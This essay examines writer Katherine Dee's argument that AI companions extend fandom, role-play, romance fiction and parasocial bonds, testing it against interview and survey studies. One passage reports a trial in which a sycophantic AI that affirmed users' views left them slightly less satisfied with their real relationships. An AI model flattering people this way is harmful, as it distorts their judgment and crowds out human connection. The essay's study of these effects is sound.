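# Katherine Dee on AI companions as a continuation of fandom and parasocial internet culture

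## Who is Katherine Dee, and what does she argue about AI companions?

Katherine Dee is an American writer on internet culture who writes the newsletter default.blog. She argues that people who befriend or fall in love with chatbots are continuing the old habits of fans, romance readers and children with imaginary friends. She says the journalists who see a chatbot boyfriend as a sign of social collapse have forgotten how teenagers once felt about the Beatles.

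In September 2026, *Reason* listed Dee as *The Spectator*'s tech correspondent and a staff critic at *Tablet*. She told the physicist Steve Hsu on his podcast that she was online by about 1997, preferred chat rooms to school, and studied film at New York University. In The Upheaval's *Katherine Dee on Our Internet Age*, an interview from about the start of 2022, she recalled starting her newsletter in late 2019 or early 2020 as a listing of events around San Francisco. By the time of that interview, readers knew her for a different thesis, that much of what people call identity politics began on the blogging site Tumblr and reached the national press through journalists who went there for stories.

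Dee's argument about chatbots resembles that earlier thesis in focusing on familiar behavior rather than its new object. She told The Upheaval that Marvel enthusiasts, K-pop devotees and fervent activists all behave alike online, whatever they believe, and that how people communicate counts for at least as much as what they communicate. This approach is productive, but a model that fits pop fans, activists and pro-anorexia forums was always likely to fit chatbot users too, so the fit is weaker evidence for her argument.

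### The terms

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone treats as a friend, partner or confidant. Some companies build chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI for this purpose, but people also use general assistants such as ChatGPT as companions. In *The People Who Fall in Love With Chatbots*, Dee uses herself as an example. During a pregnancy, she had Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, play a Jungian psychoanalyst, and she became seriously attached to it.

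A parasocial relationship is a one-sided bond that a person feels with a performer, public figure or character who does not know them. According to F Newsmagazine (2026), the sociologists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced the term in 1956 after seeing people treat television characters as friends. In their paper, "Mass Communication and Para-Social Interaction", they wrote that the performer controls the bond, and that viewers can end it but cannot direct it or make it mutual. In an essay on fictosexuality for UnHerd, Dee gives the example of a person who loves Taylor Swift or a member of the boy band BTS and knows that the affection will not be returned.

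When people with such attachments find one another, they form a fandom, which is the community and activity around a shared attachment to a story, character or celebrity. For example, Harry Potter readers write new stories about Hogwarts and post them for each other. Dee emphasizes the activity. She told The Upheaval that fans make art, keep archives, invent labels and sometimes form a mob, and that some gather around a thing they hate.

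The practice Dee knows best is role-play, improvised storytelling in text in which each participant writes as a character. She explains how it worked in The Common Reader's *Katherine Dee. Finding life where others don't*. Someone sets a scene, such as a beach. One player describes what her character does there, and another joins with a second character. Players may write only for their own characters. When a newcomer joins, the others might ignore the new character or pick a fight. Dee role-played for more than ten years and considers it closer to theater than to literature.

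Self-shipping means imagining oneself in a relationship with a fictional character, often through art or fan fiction. For example, a reader might write a new chapter of a favorite series in which she is the hero's girlfriend. Self-shippers overlap with a community known by the Japanese name yumejoshi. Fictosexuality is sexual or romantic attraction to fictional characters, and some people regard it as an orientation. The first theme in *Fictosexuality, Fictoromance, and Fictophilia* (2021), an analysis of 71 online discussions, is a "fictophilic paradox", which Dee explains as people knowing that their love is one-sided and still feeling it. The best-known case is Akihiko Kondo, a Japanese man who in 2018 held an unofficial wedding to the computer-generated pop singer Hatsune Miku, with 39 guests.

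These words cover two different kinds of bond. A celebrity crush is one-sided by definition, while a role-player has a partner who writes back. Dee counts both among the precursors of the AI companion, and it matters a good deal which one a chatbot resembles more.

### The continuity argument

Dee made the case at greatest length in the essay about Claude, which the technology publication Pirate Wires ran in spring 2025. She interviewed people attached to chatbots or fictional characters, consulted therapists and researchers, and concluded that AI companionship extends several established traditions of "imaginative intimacy", including erotic literature, fan role-play and self-shipping. She was blunter in an article for the British opinion site UnHerd on 3 August 2025, calling AI companions "a natural extension" of imaginary friends, parasocial relationships, fandom and literary erotica.

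Together, the two texts claim that the desire is old, that the depth of feeling is also old, and that the medium and its owners are new. These three claims need different evidence, and a reader could accept any one of them without the others.

Dee argues that people wanted invented partners before chatbots existed. She attributes Character.AI's billion-dollar valuation, reached in less than two years, to its having made old desires interactive. She cites Mike, a 49-year-old from a CNBC report who grew up fond of R2-D2 and the talking car in *Knight Rider*, and she sees his move to an AI companion as a short step. Her claim that the desire came first is her best supported, since the fan communities she describes were engaged in fictional romance decades before anyone could chat with a language model. It is less clear how many of today's users have such a past. Several of her interviewees came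 from communities where loving a character was already normal, but someone who opens ChatGPT for help with a spreadsheet and stays to talk about a divorce may have come to AI companionship in a different way.

Dee makes a bolder claim in the UnHerd article, where she writes that the difference between a chatbot and older objects of devotion "is responsiveness, not depth". As evidence, she reports that some of her interviewees spoke of "soul bonds" and communion, language that fans have long used for their deepest attachments. But the two people she quotes using such language in the Pirate Wires essay were describing their "fictive others", the characters they love, and she does not say that chatbots were involved. She has therefore mostly documented a similarity between people devoted to fictional characters and other fans. Her own attachment to Claude is more direct evidence. She drew pictures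 of the man she imagined behind the interface, knew all along that the software was not sentient, and compares the experience to a crush on someone in a book. However, this is only one case, and Dee has a decade of practice playing characters in text.

Dee argues that what is new is the medium, which answers its user, and the companies that own it. She is not quite consistent about this. At one point in the UnHerd article, she says the "only difference" from fan role-play is that a language model has replaced the other fans. A few paragraphs later the difference is responsiveness, and by the end it is how far corporations reach into the relationship. These claims are compatible, but they describe more than one difference, and a critic could challenge each one.

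Dee argues against two opinions. The first is that AI companions are an unprecedented threat to human connection. She cites a CBS News report that more than 70 percent of teenagers had used an AI companion and asks whether a generation is losing the ability to form real bonds. She answers that it may be, but that anyone who says so must also condemn Beatlemania and *The Lord of the Rings*. In the Pirate Wires essay, she complains that even the kindest journalism about people in love with ChatGPT treats their affection as unprecedented. Her demand for consistency is fair, but an opponent can meet it by identifying a relevant difference between chatbots and earlier objects of fandom, and Dee has already supplied a couple.

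The other opinion is that companions are a revolutionary solution to loneliness. Dee gives it much less attention and names nobody who holds it. She does not deny that chatbots comfort people; her objection is more that loneliness is the wrong place to start. It explained some of the attachments she heard about, but more of her interviewees talked about a spiritual connection. She came away thinking that these relationships reveal less about a "loneliness crisis" than about a permanent wish to connect.

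### From 2021 to 2026

She had not always put it that way. Dee gives 2021 as the year she started on the subject, but no article of hers about AI companions from that year has been found. Her interview with The Upheaval, a few months later at most, is about Tumblr, fandom and sexual politics. Near the end, she mentions that she has been thinking about text-based role-playing games, an interest that did not yet involve chatbots but from which her later argument developed.

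Dee brings up chatbots in the fictosexuality essay for UnHerd, which probably dates from 2023. She asks whether being drawn to a stranger on Tinder differs much from being drawn to a chatbot that speaks as a favorite character, since in both cases one imagines that the person is real. She made the same comparison in 2025, but the earlier essay is darker. In it, she worries that the more time people spend in imaginary worlds, the worse they become at understanding the real one.

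In a piece for UnHerd (2024), published on 26 July, Dee argued that AI boyfriends, fandom and literary erotica share a "psychological lineage". She attributed their appeal partly to isolation, saying that people turn to imaginary companions because they lack company. *Why more women will have AI boyfriends* (2024), published in the Washington Examiner on 6 September, placed AI boyfriends on a continuum with self-insert fan fiction, role-play and dating simulators, and for the first time made play the center of her explanation. It also complained that commentators discussed AI boyfriends in extreme terms or not at all, an early version of her criticism of the press, though she granted that the alarmist picture was probably closer to the truth. An undated Blaze Media article, *More people want romance with robots and cartoons*, covers similar ground and predicts that AI boyfriends will catch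 on mainly as a form of erotica.

In 2025 Dee turned to defending AI companionship. Her Pirate Wires essay appeared in early April, and an archive of her articles lists it under the 9th. In the Common Reader interview, which seems to come from the same year, Henry Oliver asked what was different about loving a fictional character today, and she answered that she did not think it was "that different". She said people think a web comic devotee is a lunatic because they do not respect web comics. Her August UnHerd article added a suspicion of the companies that own AI companions. In a *Spectator* column, apparently from 2026, she returned to Kondo and his hologram bride and repeated that people have fallen in love with fictional characters throughout history. She has made much the same comparison since about 2023, but at first she saw the danger in the retreat into fantasy, and by August 2025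 she saw it chiefly in the firms that sell that fantasy.

### Streamers and influencers

Dee bases her argument about AI companions on fictional characters, role-play, romance fiction, and traditional celebrities such as pop stars. She never mentions streamers in her two main texts and barely mentions influencers. The texts therefore only partly support a common summary of her view, which is that AI companions grew out of parasocial internet culture as a whole, including streamers, influencers, and fandoms.

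Dee was nonetheless interested in internet celebrities. In March 2025, weeks before the Pirate Wires essay, she published essays about Belle Delphine, an English internet celebrity, and the conservative influencer Ashley St. Clair. She also had a theory that would have covered them. She told The Upheaval that the internet raises some people up as "doers" and leaves most of us to watch, and that the doers become the objects of fandom.

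Dee comes closest to joining the two subjects in the August 2025 UnHerd article. Replika sells "relationship upgrades" and Character.AI charges extra for better memory, which she calls the commodification of parasocial relationships, "just as OnlyFans and Substack are". She sells a newsletter herself, and she told Hsu that subscribers are probably paying more for a glimpse into her life, "almost" a parasocial thing, than for the work. But in the UnHerd remark she is comparing business models, and she does not claim that people feel about a chatbot what they feel about a creator on OnlyFans.

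The Blaze Media article gives a reason to doubt that they do. Summarizing the skeptics in her part of social media, who thought AI girlfriends would not displace women, Dee notes that even an OnlyFans model offers some promise, however small, of reaching a real person. Mishra (2026) makes the same distinction in *From Spectator to Specimen*, since an influencer, unlike a chatbot, is a real person. Dee's argument is probably stronger for relying on fictional characters, because there is no real Mr. Darcy to reach either.

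Dee's latest writing on fame does not connect fandom to chatbots. In *The rise of the non-celebrity celebrity*, a book review published in Reason on 29 September 2026, she describes people who have a fandom without being celebrities or even influencers. Her example is Braden Peters, now famous as Clavicular. When she first noticed him, in the spring of 2025, he was a good-looking forum moderator with fewer than 20,000 TikTok followers, and strangers were already setting his photographs to music. She complains that the book neglects how the internet has changed fame among ordinary people, which has made it hard to say who counts as a public figure. One could argue that if a man can acquire a fandom while selling nothing and performing very little, the object of a fandom need not do much, and a chatbot might qualify. Dee came close to saying so in the Pirate Wires essay, where she wrote that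 if Claude had a fandom, she was in it.

Other writers had already found a more literal link between parasocial relationships and AI companions. Waite (2023), in *Are AI-powered 'virtual girlfriends' fuelling parasocial relationships?*, reported that the influencers Amouranth and Caryn Marjorie were letting fans pay by the minute to talk to chatbot versions of themselves. These chatbots combine the parasocial relationship and the AI companion in one product. Neither of Dee's two main texts mentions them.

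## Which older habits does she say AI companions continue?

Dee's list of precursors changes from article to article. She gives the most attention to romance fiction, imagined relationships with fictional characters, celebrity crushes, imaginary friends and religious devotion. In the Pirate Wires essay, she adds sex toys and robosexuality (the love of technology for its own sake) but says little about either.

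### Romance novels and chat rooms

Dee traces the history of romance fiction in the most detail. In July 2024 she wrote in UnHerd that the modern romance grew out of the sentimental novels of the 18th and 19th centuries. In the 1930s the British publisher Mills & Boon settled on a formula in which a brooding hero and an innocent heroine overcome obstacles to reach a happy ending. The genre boomed in the 1970s, and then the internet changed it. People began to meet in Multi-User Dungeons (MUDs), shared text-only worlds, and later in chat rooms and forums. They invented idealized versions of themselves and played out romances that often turned erotic. Dee thinks these conversations served much the same purpose as the novels, and presents the AI boyfriend as the next stage.

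According to Dee, AI companions offer the same safety as the older habits, letting a woman play out an experience with a man without risking violence, embarrassment or heartbreak. Jeremy Fox, a therapist Dee consulted for the Pirate Wires essay, calls AI companions "courtship simulators". Amelia, a 24-year-old student from a conservative Christian background, told Dee that AI companionship had helped her work out what she wanted from a relationship without fear of rejection or guilt.

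Novels are safe and chatbots are fairly safe, but chat rooms were not. Anyone who flirted in a MUD was dealing with a stranger who could mock her or lose interest. A chatbot combines the safety of a novel with a partner that writes back, which neither novels nor chat rooms did.

Writers' habits give Dee better evidence that AI companions descend from fandom. She told The Common Reader that former writers of erotic fan fiction wrote many of the teen romances popular on TikTok, and that some fan fiction began as role-play between two people. Some sites now let users publish their role-plays with bots, and she expects someone to turn a good one into a story. If that happens, the link is more than a resemblance, because the same people are carrying the same habits from one form to the next.

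### Peter and the missing warmth

Dee's most detailed example of an online romance appears in her UnHerd essay on fictosexuality and comes from the sociologist Sherry Turkle's book *Life on the Screen*. A young man named Peter fell in love with a woman in a MUD, and for months they knew each other only through text. He called the relationship intellectual, emotionally supportive and erotic, and found their typed sex life fulfilling. Eventually he flew from North Carolina to Oregon to meet her, but there was no chemistry. He told Turkle that real life had given him "too much information."

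Peter went back to his chat logs to look for the relationship but struggled to find it. When Turkle asked where the warmth and the sense of complicity and empathy had been, he did not know, and he concluded that he must have invented it.

Dee uses Peter to argue that people imagine what they can't learn about someone through a screen. Text tells us less about a person than meeting them does, so we fill in the rest, usually without noticing, and tend to imagine what we want. Peter fell in love with a woman he had partly made up. Dee says this brought the affair closer to literature than to real intimacy. She finds the same process in ordinary life, such as when a reader pictures a novel's charming Englishman as Timothée Chalamet, or when a friend's smiley face makes a message suddenly seem creepy. She suggests that all crushes begin as crushes on fictional characters, because we imagine people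 before we know them.

In 2025 Dee explained her feelings for Claude in the same way. She wrote that she had used the chatbot "as a canvas" and wondered how many times she had done that with people online.

The story shows that a relationship can feel much warmer than its transcript looks, but Peter may not have invented the warmth. He reread the logs after a disappointing meeting, which may have colored what he saw, and a log does not preserve the excitement of waiting for a reply. The comparison with chatbots is also imperfect. Someone who rereads months of messages from an affectionate chatbot will find plenty of warmth in them, because the software produced it, but has to imagine that somebody meant it. Dee also worries that the internet lets people postpone the clash between fantasy and reality. Peter eventually faced that clash when he went to Oregon, but a person in love with a chatbot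 has nobody to meet.

### Characters and celebrities

Self-shippers have to change their habits the least to take up an AI companion. They already have a romance with a character and are used to writing scenes for it. Tamara, a 26-year-old in the yumejoshi community, told Dee that using AI was "essentially roleplaying, but on your own time". Dee also interviewed a young man called Puppet, who loves a character from the web comic *Homestuck*. She told The Common Reader that when she asked him what the relationship looked like, he said he writes, draws and fantasizes. He had also bought a body pillow. Dee did something similar with Claude, writing scripts in his voice and having a voice generator read them aloud.

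Some people have gone from loving a character to loving a chatbot that plays the character. In late 2025, Yurina Noguchi symbolically married Klaus, an AI persona of her favorite video game character, at a ceremony in western Japan where the persona appeared on her phone screen. The wedding planner told reporters that he arranges at least one virtual character wedding a month, according to Psychiatric Times (2026).

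Dee's own reporting suggests, though, that many fans are not keen users of AI companions, which is surprising if the companions simply extend fandom. She told The Common Reader that fan communities mostly disapprove of AI-written fan fiction. Fans object to how companies gather training data, and they value the effort and love that go into a story, even a bad one. They are more divided about role-playing with bots. In Blaze Media she reported that many fictosexuals and committed fans cannot fully suspend disbelief with an AI companion. They find it fun but less satisfying than the daydreaming or writing they already do.

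Dee compares fictosexuality to celebrity crushes, which are far more common, to make it seem less strange. Both involve the "fictophilic paradox" of knowingly one-sided love. She quotes the novelist Cassandra Clare, who wrote in 2003 that crushes on characters are "one-sided, but strangely satisfying for all that". Dee admits that some fans forget their love is one-sided. In the UnHerd essay, she mentions a woman who went viral on TikTok for believing she was in a relationship with Enrique Iglesias.

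Chatbot users often express the same paradox. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, quotes one member who wrote, "I know he's not 'real' but I still love him." Another member fell for the rapper Drake's voice in a song and now talks every day to an AI version of him. Unlike a Taylor Swift fan, who knows that Swift does not love her back, a chatbot user receives declarations of love from a partner she knows is software.

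### Imaginary friends and play

Dee bases her argument about play on Marjorie Taylor's book *Imaginary Companions and the Children Who Create Them*. In the Washington Examiner, she reports Taylor's finding that children sometimes use elaborate pretend play to deal with trauma, but that most do not. A child who invents a language for an imaginary friend is probably creative and socially adept. Taylor also found that adults keep pretending but call it something else, such as historical reenactment or tabletop gaming. Dee concludes that for many women an AI boyfriend is simply fun, and that the technology works as a prop, like a stick that a child uses as a sword.

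This usefully corrects the assumption that anyone with an AI boyfriend must be unwell. But Taylor studied companions that children make up themselves, whereas a company's software writes half of the conversation with an AI boyfriend. Dee does not explain why reassuring findings about children should apply to adults. Her own example of imaginative play is also odd, because her playmate is human. She makes pictures with the image generator Midjourney and invites a friend to role-play in the world the pictures suggest.

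The Reddit study by Pataranutaporn and colleagues offers a rough check. Entertainment and fun was the main reason given for continued use in 15.1 percent of posts, compared with 23.3 percent for romantic companionship. The researchers classed 7.5 percent of posts as conscious role-play and 42.2 percent as treating the AI as fairly or very human, with a strong suspension of disbelief. Some of that larger group could also fit Dee's account, since she says she believed in her analyst the way a theater audience believes in Macbeth until the curtain closes. Researchers also have trouble separating role-play from emotional connection. *My Dataset of Love (2025)*, which included interviews with people in AI romances, concluded that companions stir the imagination and enrich role-play, but left open whether role-playing through an AI app amounts to an emotional connection with the AI.

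### Religious devotion

The oldest habit Dee compares to AI companionship is religious love. In her UnHerd essay, she points out that mystics once commonly described ecstatic love after visions of the divine, and that people regard Dante's love for Beatrice as romantic although he claimed to have met her only twice. She told The Common Reader that Puppet seemed very similar to Mirabai, a 16th-century Hindu mystic who wrote devotional poems to the god Krishna, and she thinks people would not call Puppet crazy if he were making great art for Venus.

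Dee is probably right about the snobbery. A larger problem with the comparison is that Mirabai did not think Krishna was fictional. A worshipper believes that her god exists and can love her, while the fictophilic paradox depends on knowing that the beloved does not exist and cannot love back. P., a fictosexual in his late twenties, comes closest to connecting the two. He told Dee that he used to be Pentecostal, and that his bond with his character nourishes him more than his relationships with people do. His case suggests that some of the feelings people have for a god can carry over to a fictional character.

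Dee connects the spiritual theme more directly to AI in her newsletter, where she describes chatbots as "thoughtforms", an occult term for beings that people supposedly create by concentrating on them. The term suits her version of Claude, which she built up from drawings, scripts and a synthetic voice. It fits better than the comparison to Krishna because someone who believes in a thoughtform accepts that she helped to make it.

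Dee also uses religion to explain why fandom matters so much now. She told The Common Reader that organized religion, national identity and shared public places have all eroded, and that fandom is what remains. This is in slight tension with her claim that nothing much has changed. The feelings may be old, but if people once took them to church and now take them to a web comic or a chatbot, society has changed a good deal.

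### What the interviews show

The Pirate Wires essay quotes or describes six people attached to chatbots or characters, but only Tamara, Amelia, T. and Nicholas clearly used a chatbot. T. created an original character on Character.AI during a bad period. She would come home and argue with him, trying to make him hate her, and cry when he told her she was not a monster. Nicholas became attached to a bot that played Asuka from the anime *Neon Genesis Evangelion*. The other two, P. and Eva, talked about the fictional characters they love. Eva, a 27-year-old asexual woman who belongs to self-shipping communities, called her relationship "a love letter to myself".

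Separating the two groups weakens Dee's conclusion that spiritual connection was a more common theme than loneliness. Her examples of loneliness, T. and Nicholas, are half of the identifiable chatbot users, whereas P. used his religious language about a character. *The Arc of Artificial Romance (2026)* reports that earlier research found loneliness, isolation and dissatisfaction with human relationships to be among the main reasons people turned to AI companions. Dee's interviews give little reason to doubt that finding.

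Dee describes her own case most fully. She turned to Claude for support partly out of curiosity about the technology, using a long prompt written by ChatGPT to have Claude play her analyst. He told her that her fantasy of running away to Cambodia was really a wish to escape everyone's demands, and she felt understood. When their conversations reached Claude's memory limit, at around 500 pages, she started again and trained the new chat to play the same man. At one point she was paying for several accounts. She tried erotic role-play and Claude refused, but she remained fond of the analyst. After the baby was born, her affection faded "like an old crush", and she found she no longer needed him.

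She presents this as evidence that a chatbot can inspire the kind of crush people have on characters. It equally supports a simpler explanation, that an exhausted person found something that helped and gave it up when she no longer needed help. Her long experience of role-play may explain how she made Claude so vivid, but not why she went to him.

Dee's interviews are good evidence that some people come to AI companions through fandom, and they show what that feels like. She found her interviewees largely in fan communities, so we can't use the interviews to estimate how common this is.

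### How people in one community began

The Reddit study is the best test of how widely Dee's account applies. Pataranutaporn and colleagues examined r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a community with more than 27,000 members that welcomes users of any chatbot. They collected its 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025. A program grouped the posts by meaning, Claude Sonnet 4 described each group, and human researchers checked the descriptions. The team then had Claude classify every post on 19 questions, including how the relationship started. They repeated the classification with GPT-5-nano, and the two models agreed only moderately.

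Only 16.7 percent of the posts described how the writer had started using an AI companion. The attachment was unintentional in 10.2 percent of all posts, and the writer had gone looking for a companion in 6.5 percent, so about three in five of the posts that gave an origin described an accident. The paper's overview attributes all of these accidents to "productivity-focused interactions", but its detailed breakdown gives 6.6 percent for productivity, with entertainment and general curiosity making up most of the rest. That 6.6 percent is still about 100 people who said, more or less, that they had opened a chatbot to get something done and become attached to it. Many more posts mentioned ChatGPT (36.7 percent) than Character.AI (2.6 percent), the platform that T. used.

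*Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships (2026)*, a smaller interview study, had similar findings. Sixteen participants began out of curiosity, prompted either by the technology or by seeing other people with AI partners on social media. Only one set out to date an AI.

These numbers are a problem for Dee if she means that AI companions grew out of fan communities and draw their users from them. Fandom would explain Tamara, Noguchi and perhaps Dee herself, but not the large group of users whose attachments began in ordinary conversation.

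The figures are too weak to establish how large that group is. They come from popular posts in one forum, and fans of particular characters may well gather elsewhere. Members also have a reason to say that love took them by surprise. Pataranutaporn and colleagues note that newcomers repeatedly stress the "organic" growth of their relationships, which lets them present themselves as sensible rather than desperate for company. *Me and My Bot* (Fabes, 2026) gives another reason for caution about such forums. Fabes had language models code 5,504 posts from eight AI companion communities, and only 45 percent concerned the writer's own relationship with a bot, even though his search terms favored talk about relationships.

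Dee could also reply that an accidental beginning proves very little. Hardly anyone opens *Pride and Prejudice* intending to fall for Mr. Darcy. The study recorded why people first used a chatbot, and a woman who came for help with work may have spent her teens writing herself into Harry Potter. Dee's argument doesn't require such a past, since she thinks fictosexuality is an extreme form of something everyone experiences. *The AI Amplifier Effect (2026)*, an academic paper on human-AI intimacy, similarly cites Kondo and fictosexuality as signs that people can form deep romantic attachments to nonhuman partners, and argues that parasocial bonds with AI can deepen into something like romance.

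Her most interesting reply would be to look at what the Reddit users do once they are attached. The largest group of posts, nearly 20 percent, is about pictures of the user with the companion. Members also invent homes and histories for their partners and take them on imaginary trips. One member, who married two chatbots modeled on existing characters, carries plushies of them everywhere. A self-shipper would recognize much of this. But couples took photographs of each other long before self-shipping, and members also propose, exchange rings and celebrate anniversaries. Pataranutaporn and colleagues see in the rings the customs of ordinary human relationships.

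If Dee counts everyone who has ever had a crush or imagined a stranger's face, her account covers people who became attached by accident, but it reveals little about fandom. To defend the stronger version of her claim, she would need evidence that people with a history of fan fiction or role-play are more likely than others to become attached to a chatbot. Neither her interviews nor the Reddit study compares the two groups.

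## Does the comparison hold when the companion answers back?

In her August 2025 article for UnHerd, Dee says that chatbots differ from older objects of devotion in "responsiveness, not depth". This may concede more than she intends, because the lack of a reply made many of the older bonds parasocial in Horton and Wohl's sense.

*How Do Fans Use AI Social Chatbots?* points out that celebrities and characters generally lack the means to address fans individually. A chatbot, by contrast, answers the user's own words, may remember what they told it last month, and adapts to them. So either a bond with a chatbot is not parasocial, and Dee loses one of her main comparisons, or the word has come to mean something wider. In the second case she can keep the comparison, but the shared label no longer shows that the two bonds are alike.

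### A wider word

Cambridge Dictionary updated its definition of "parasocial" in September 2025 to include relationships with AI, according to Smithsonian Magazine (2025), and then chose it as its word of the year. The University of Cambridge's *Why people form parasocial relationships* (2025) gives the new definition, which covers a connection that someone feels with a famous person they do not know, a fictional character or "an artificial intelligence". The definition does not require the other side to stay silent, although the publisher's announcement still describes bonds with celebrities, influencers and chatbots as one-sided. Because dictionary editors record how people use words, the entry is good evidence that many people already group chatbots with celebrities, as Dee does, but it doesn't show whether they are right to.

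Researchers disagree about whether "parasocial" fits chatbots. A 2025 review by Liu cautioned against applying the term uncritically, because chatbots are more reciprocal and adaptive than anything Horton and Wohl described. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026), a paper on personalized AI agents, cites Liu's caution but keeps the term on the ground that the software has no inner life.

Dee's best reply is that a chatbot can answer without caring, so the feeling may still be one-sided. Mishra describes chatbot users as "confiding in systems that cannot confide back". Many users seem to accept this. The participants in *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) were deeply attached to chatbots but denied that the chatbots were sentient. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review of research on relationships, uses the term "dual consciousness" for feeling connected to a chatbot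 while knowing that it cannot care, which is very close to the fictophilic paradox.

The reply works only if caring is what matters, though. The same review argues that people feel close to a partner, human or not, when they perceive that partner as responsive. In one experiment it describes, people talked to a chatbot about something stressful, and their stress fell most when the chatbot both validated their feelings and disclosed something about itself. Mr. Darcy cannot respond to a reader in this way. A chatbot user also has control that a television viewer lacks, because she can change the plot, rewrite her partner's personality or ask for a different answer. This gives her more power over the relationship than a fan has over an idol, and more than anyone should expect to have over a friend.

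Dee's strongest precedent here is role-play rather than idol fandom, since role-players always had a partner who wrote back. But role-play raises a different problem, which is whether it matters that those partners were people.

### Role-play with people and with bots

Dee said the "only difference" between fan role-play and its AI version was that a language model had replaced the other fans, but she described several more to The Common Reader. Bots are always available, and people can say anything to them without embarrassment. In the published role-plays with bots that she had read, users dropped the etiquette people observe with each other and, in sexual scenes, went straight to the point. If a scene goes badly, the user can start again, reword the prompt or find another bot. Dee thought this "might take away from that social aspect" of role-play. Tamara, the self-shipper she interviewed,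 saw it as an advantage that her plots with AI did not have to cater to other people.

On the forums Dee grew up with, a player had to give strangers a reason to answer. A bot answers everybody, which is easier on beginners, but they learn less about other people.

Dee worries more about taste. She asked what would happen to a generation that knows only prompting and has had no time to develop its own perception. Her interviewer, Henry Oliver, objected that people could have said the same about her and the role-playing forums. She replied that everything in those role-plays came from herself and other people, whereas someone who goes to AI "too fresh" does not know how it will limit them. She allowed that such people might also innovate more. Her answer is hard to reconcile with the UnHerd article, because if other players were what kept the game open, replacing them with a model is a substantial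 change.

Tomlinson (2026), in *AI, gaming fandom, and reshaping the fan fiction landscape*, found limits of roughly this kind. Tomlinson followed online forums for three video games, *Dragon Age*, *Baldur's Gate 3* and *Love and Deepspace*, for between nine and 25 months, and added forums for users of Character.AI and a similar app, Talkie. Gay and lesbian users complained that the bots kept turning their romances straight. One reported getting "gender swapped" frequently unless the prompt made clear the romance was gay, and a lesbian user said female characters kept calling her a man. Tomlinson had the same trouble when testing the apps. Fan fiction has long let people write the gay romances that the original story left out, so users lose something when a bot steers the story toward convention. These users knew what story they wanted, so they noticed and pushed back, which Dee's beginners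 might not do.

The study also complicates Dee's report that fans are more open to role-playing with bots than to AI-written fan fiction. She had heard some fans defend AI because it helps people who write poorly or whose first language is not English. On the Character.AI forum, Tomlinson found people who clearly thought of the app as fandom. One called it "interactive Wattpad", after the site where people post fan fiction, and others liked role-playing without being judged or having to find a time that suited everyone. Talkie users did much the same things with well-known characters but rarely used fan vocabulary. This fits Dee's argument, since it suggests people can take up a fan's habits without thinking of themselves as fans.

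Fans outside the apps were less welcoming. When someone on a forum for admirers of Astarion, a character in *Baldur's Gate 3*, asked whether others talked to AI versions of him, the replies were largely hostile. Fans objected to AI's environmental impact and to companies training models on fan fiction without crediting its writers. One said that parasocial relationships were fine, "we all do it", and that fan fiction and role-play exist for that purpose, but that Character.AI "really blurs lines" between fiction and reality. This fan agrees with Dee's account of fandom but not with her conclusion about chatbots. Tomlinson did not count opinions, so we can't tell how common each view is, but the openness Dee noticed may exist mainly among people who already use the bots.

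### Continuity and change

Several researchers accept that AI companions come out of fandom but think something important has changed. In *Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality*, a paper for the AI ethics conference AIES, Bhat (2025) analyzed an anonymous survey of 344 Character.AI users. Bhat agrees with Dee that the platform builds on existing attachments by letting people talk to characters they love, and places it in a line with cosplay and fan fiction. But Bhat argues that companions "do not merely extend fan practices". Fans normally treat characters as openly fictional and write about them together, whereas a companion acts as if it shared a history with the user, although it has no emotional understanding, cannot be held to account and cannot repair a relationship it has damaged. Bhat calls this "synthetic relationality".

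The survey supports the argument less than the theory does. Respondents described compulsive use, confused boundaries and turning to bots instead of people. All of them used Character.AI, so their answers cannot show that these problems are rarer among fans who write stories or role-play with each other. Dee herself role-played for a decade and says it took up most of her time, which would count as heavy use of any app.

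Other studies of companion users reach similar conclusions with the same limitation. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), also about role-play on Character.AI, raises the possibility that an illusion of reciprocity makes these bonds stronger than one-way ones. Some of the users it studied had missed real-life engagements to spend more time on the site. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers, the researchers infer that AI companionship is a distinctive form of relationship, not just an existing kind moved to a new medium.

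Sherry Turkle, the source of the story about Peter that Dee has used for years, considers how the change affects human relationships. In *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are*, a September podcast interview about her book *Artificial Intimacy* (Hayes, 2026), she said, "We start to judge our human interactions by what the chatbot can deliver." Dee could answer that Mr. Darcy also sets a standard few men can meet. But a chatbot competes with a person's friends at listening, while readers know that Mr. Darcy isn't listening to them.

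Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, came close to testing Turkle's claim. They randomly assigned 1,364 people either to discuss personal matters for three weeks with an AI that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them, or to a group with no assigned AI. People who talked to the affirming AI were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions afterward than those who had the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They did not spend less time with others, but they felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives, and that narrower gap statistically accounted for much of the drop in satisfaction.

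That is roughly the comparison Turkle describes, though the effect is small and came from flattery. The neutral AI also answered people, so the result counts against flattering responses rather than talking machines in general.

### What the trials measured

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial of chatbot use, run by researchers at MIT and at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or any topic they chose. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

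Participants given either voice version finished slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. Those assigned personal topics finished slightly lonelier, but less dependent, than those free to choose their topic. The researchers assigned people to versions at random, but they also adjusted for time spent chatting, which complicates the comparisons because that time varied by version.

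The more famous result, that heavy users were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, is a correlation. Participants decided for themselves how long to chat, and lonely people may have chatted more. Loneliness and socializing both fell a little across the whole study, but every group used a chatbot, so a holiday or a change of season could explain both declines. On average, participants chatted for little more than five minutes a day, and most had never used a companion app.

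Typed conversations were more emotional than spoken ones, and people disclosed more in them, a secondary finding that fits Dee's account fairly well. Fang and colleagues suggest that text lets users imagine whatever voice or personality they like, which is how Dee explains both Peter's affair and her own attachment to Claude. They also offer a more mundane explanation for the disclosures, that typing is more private than talking aloud.

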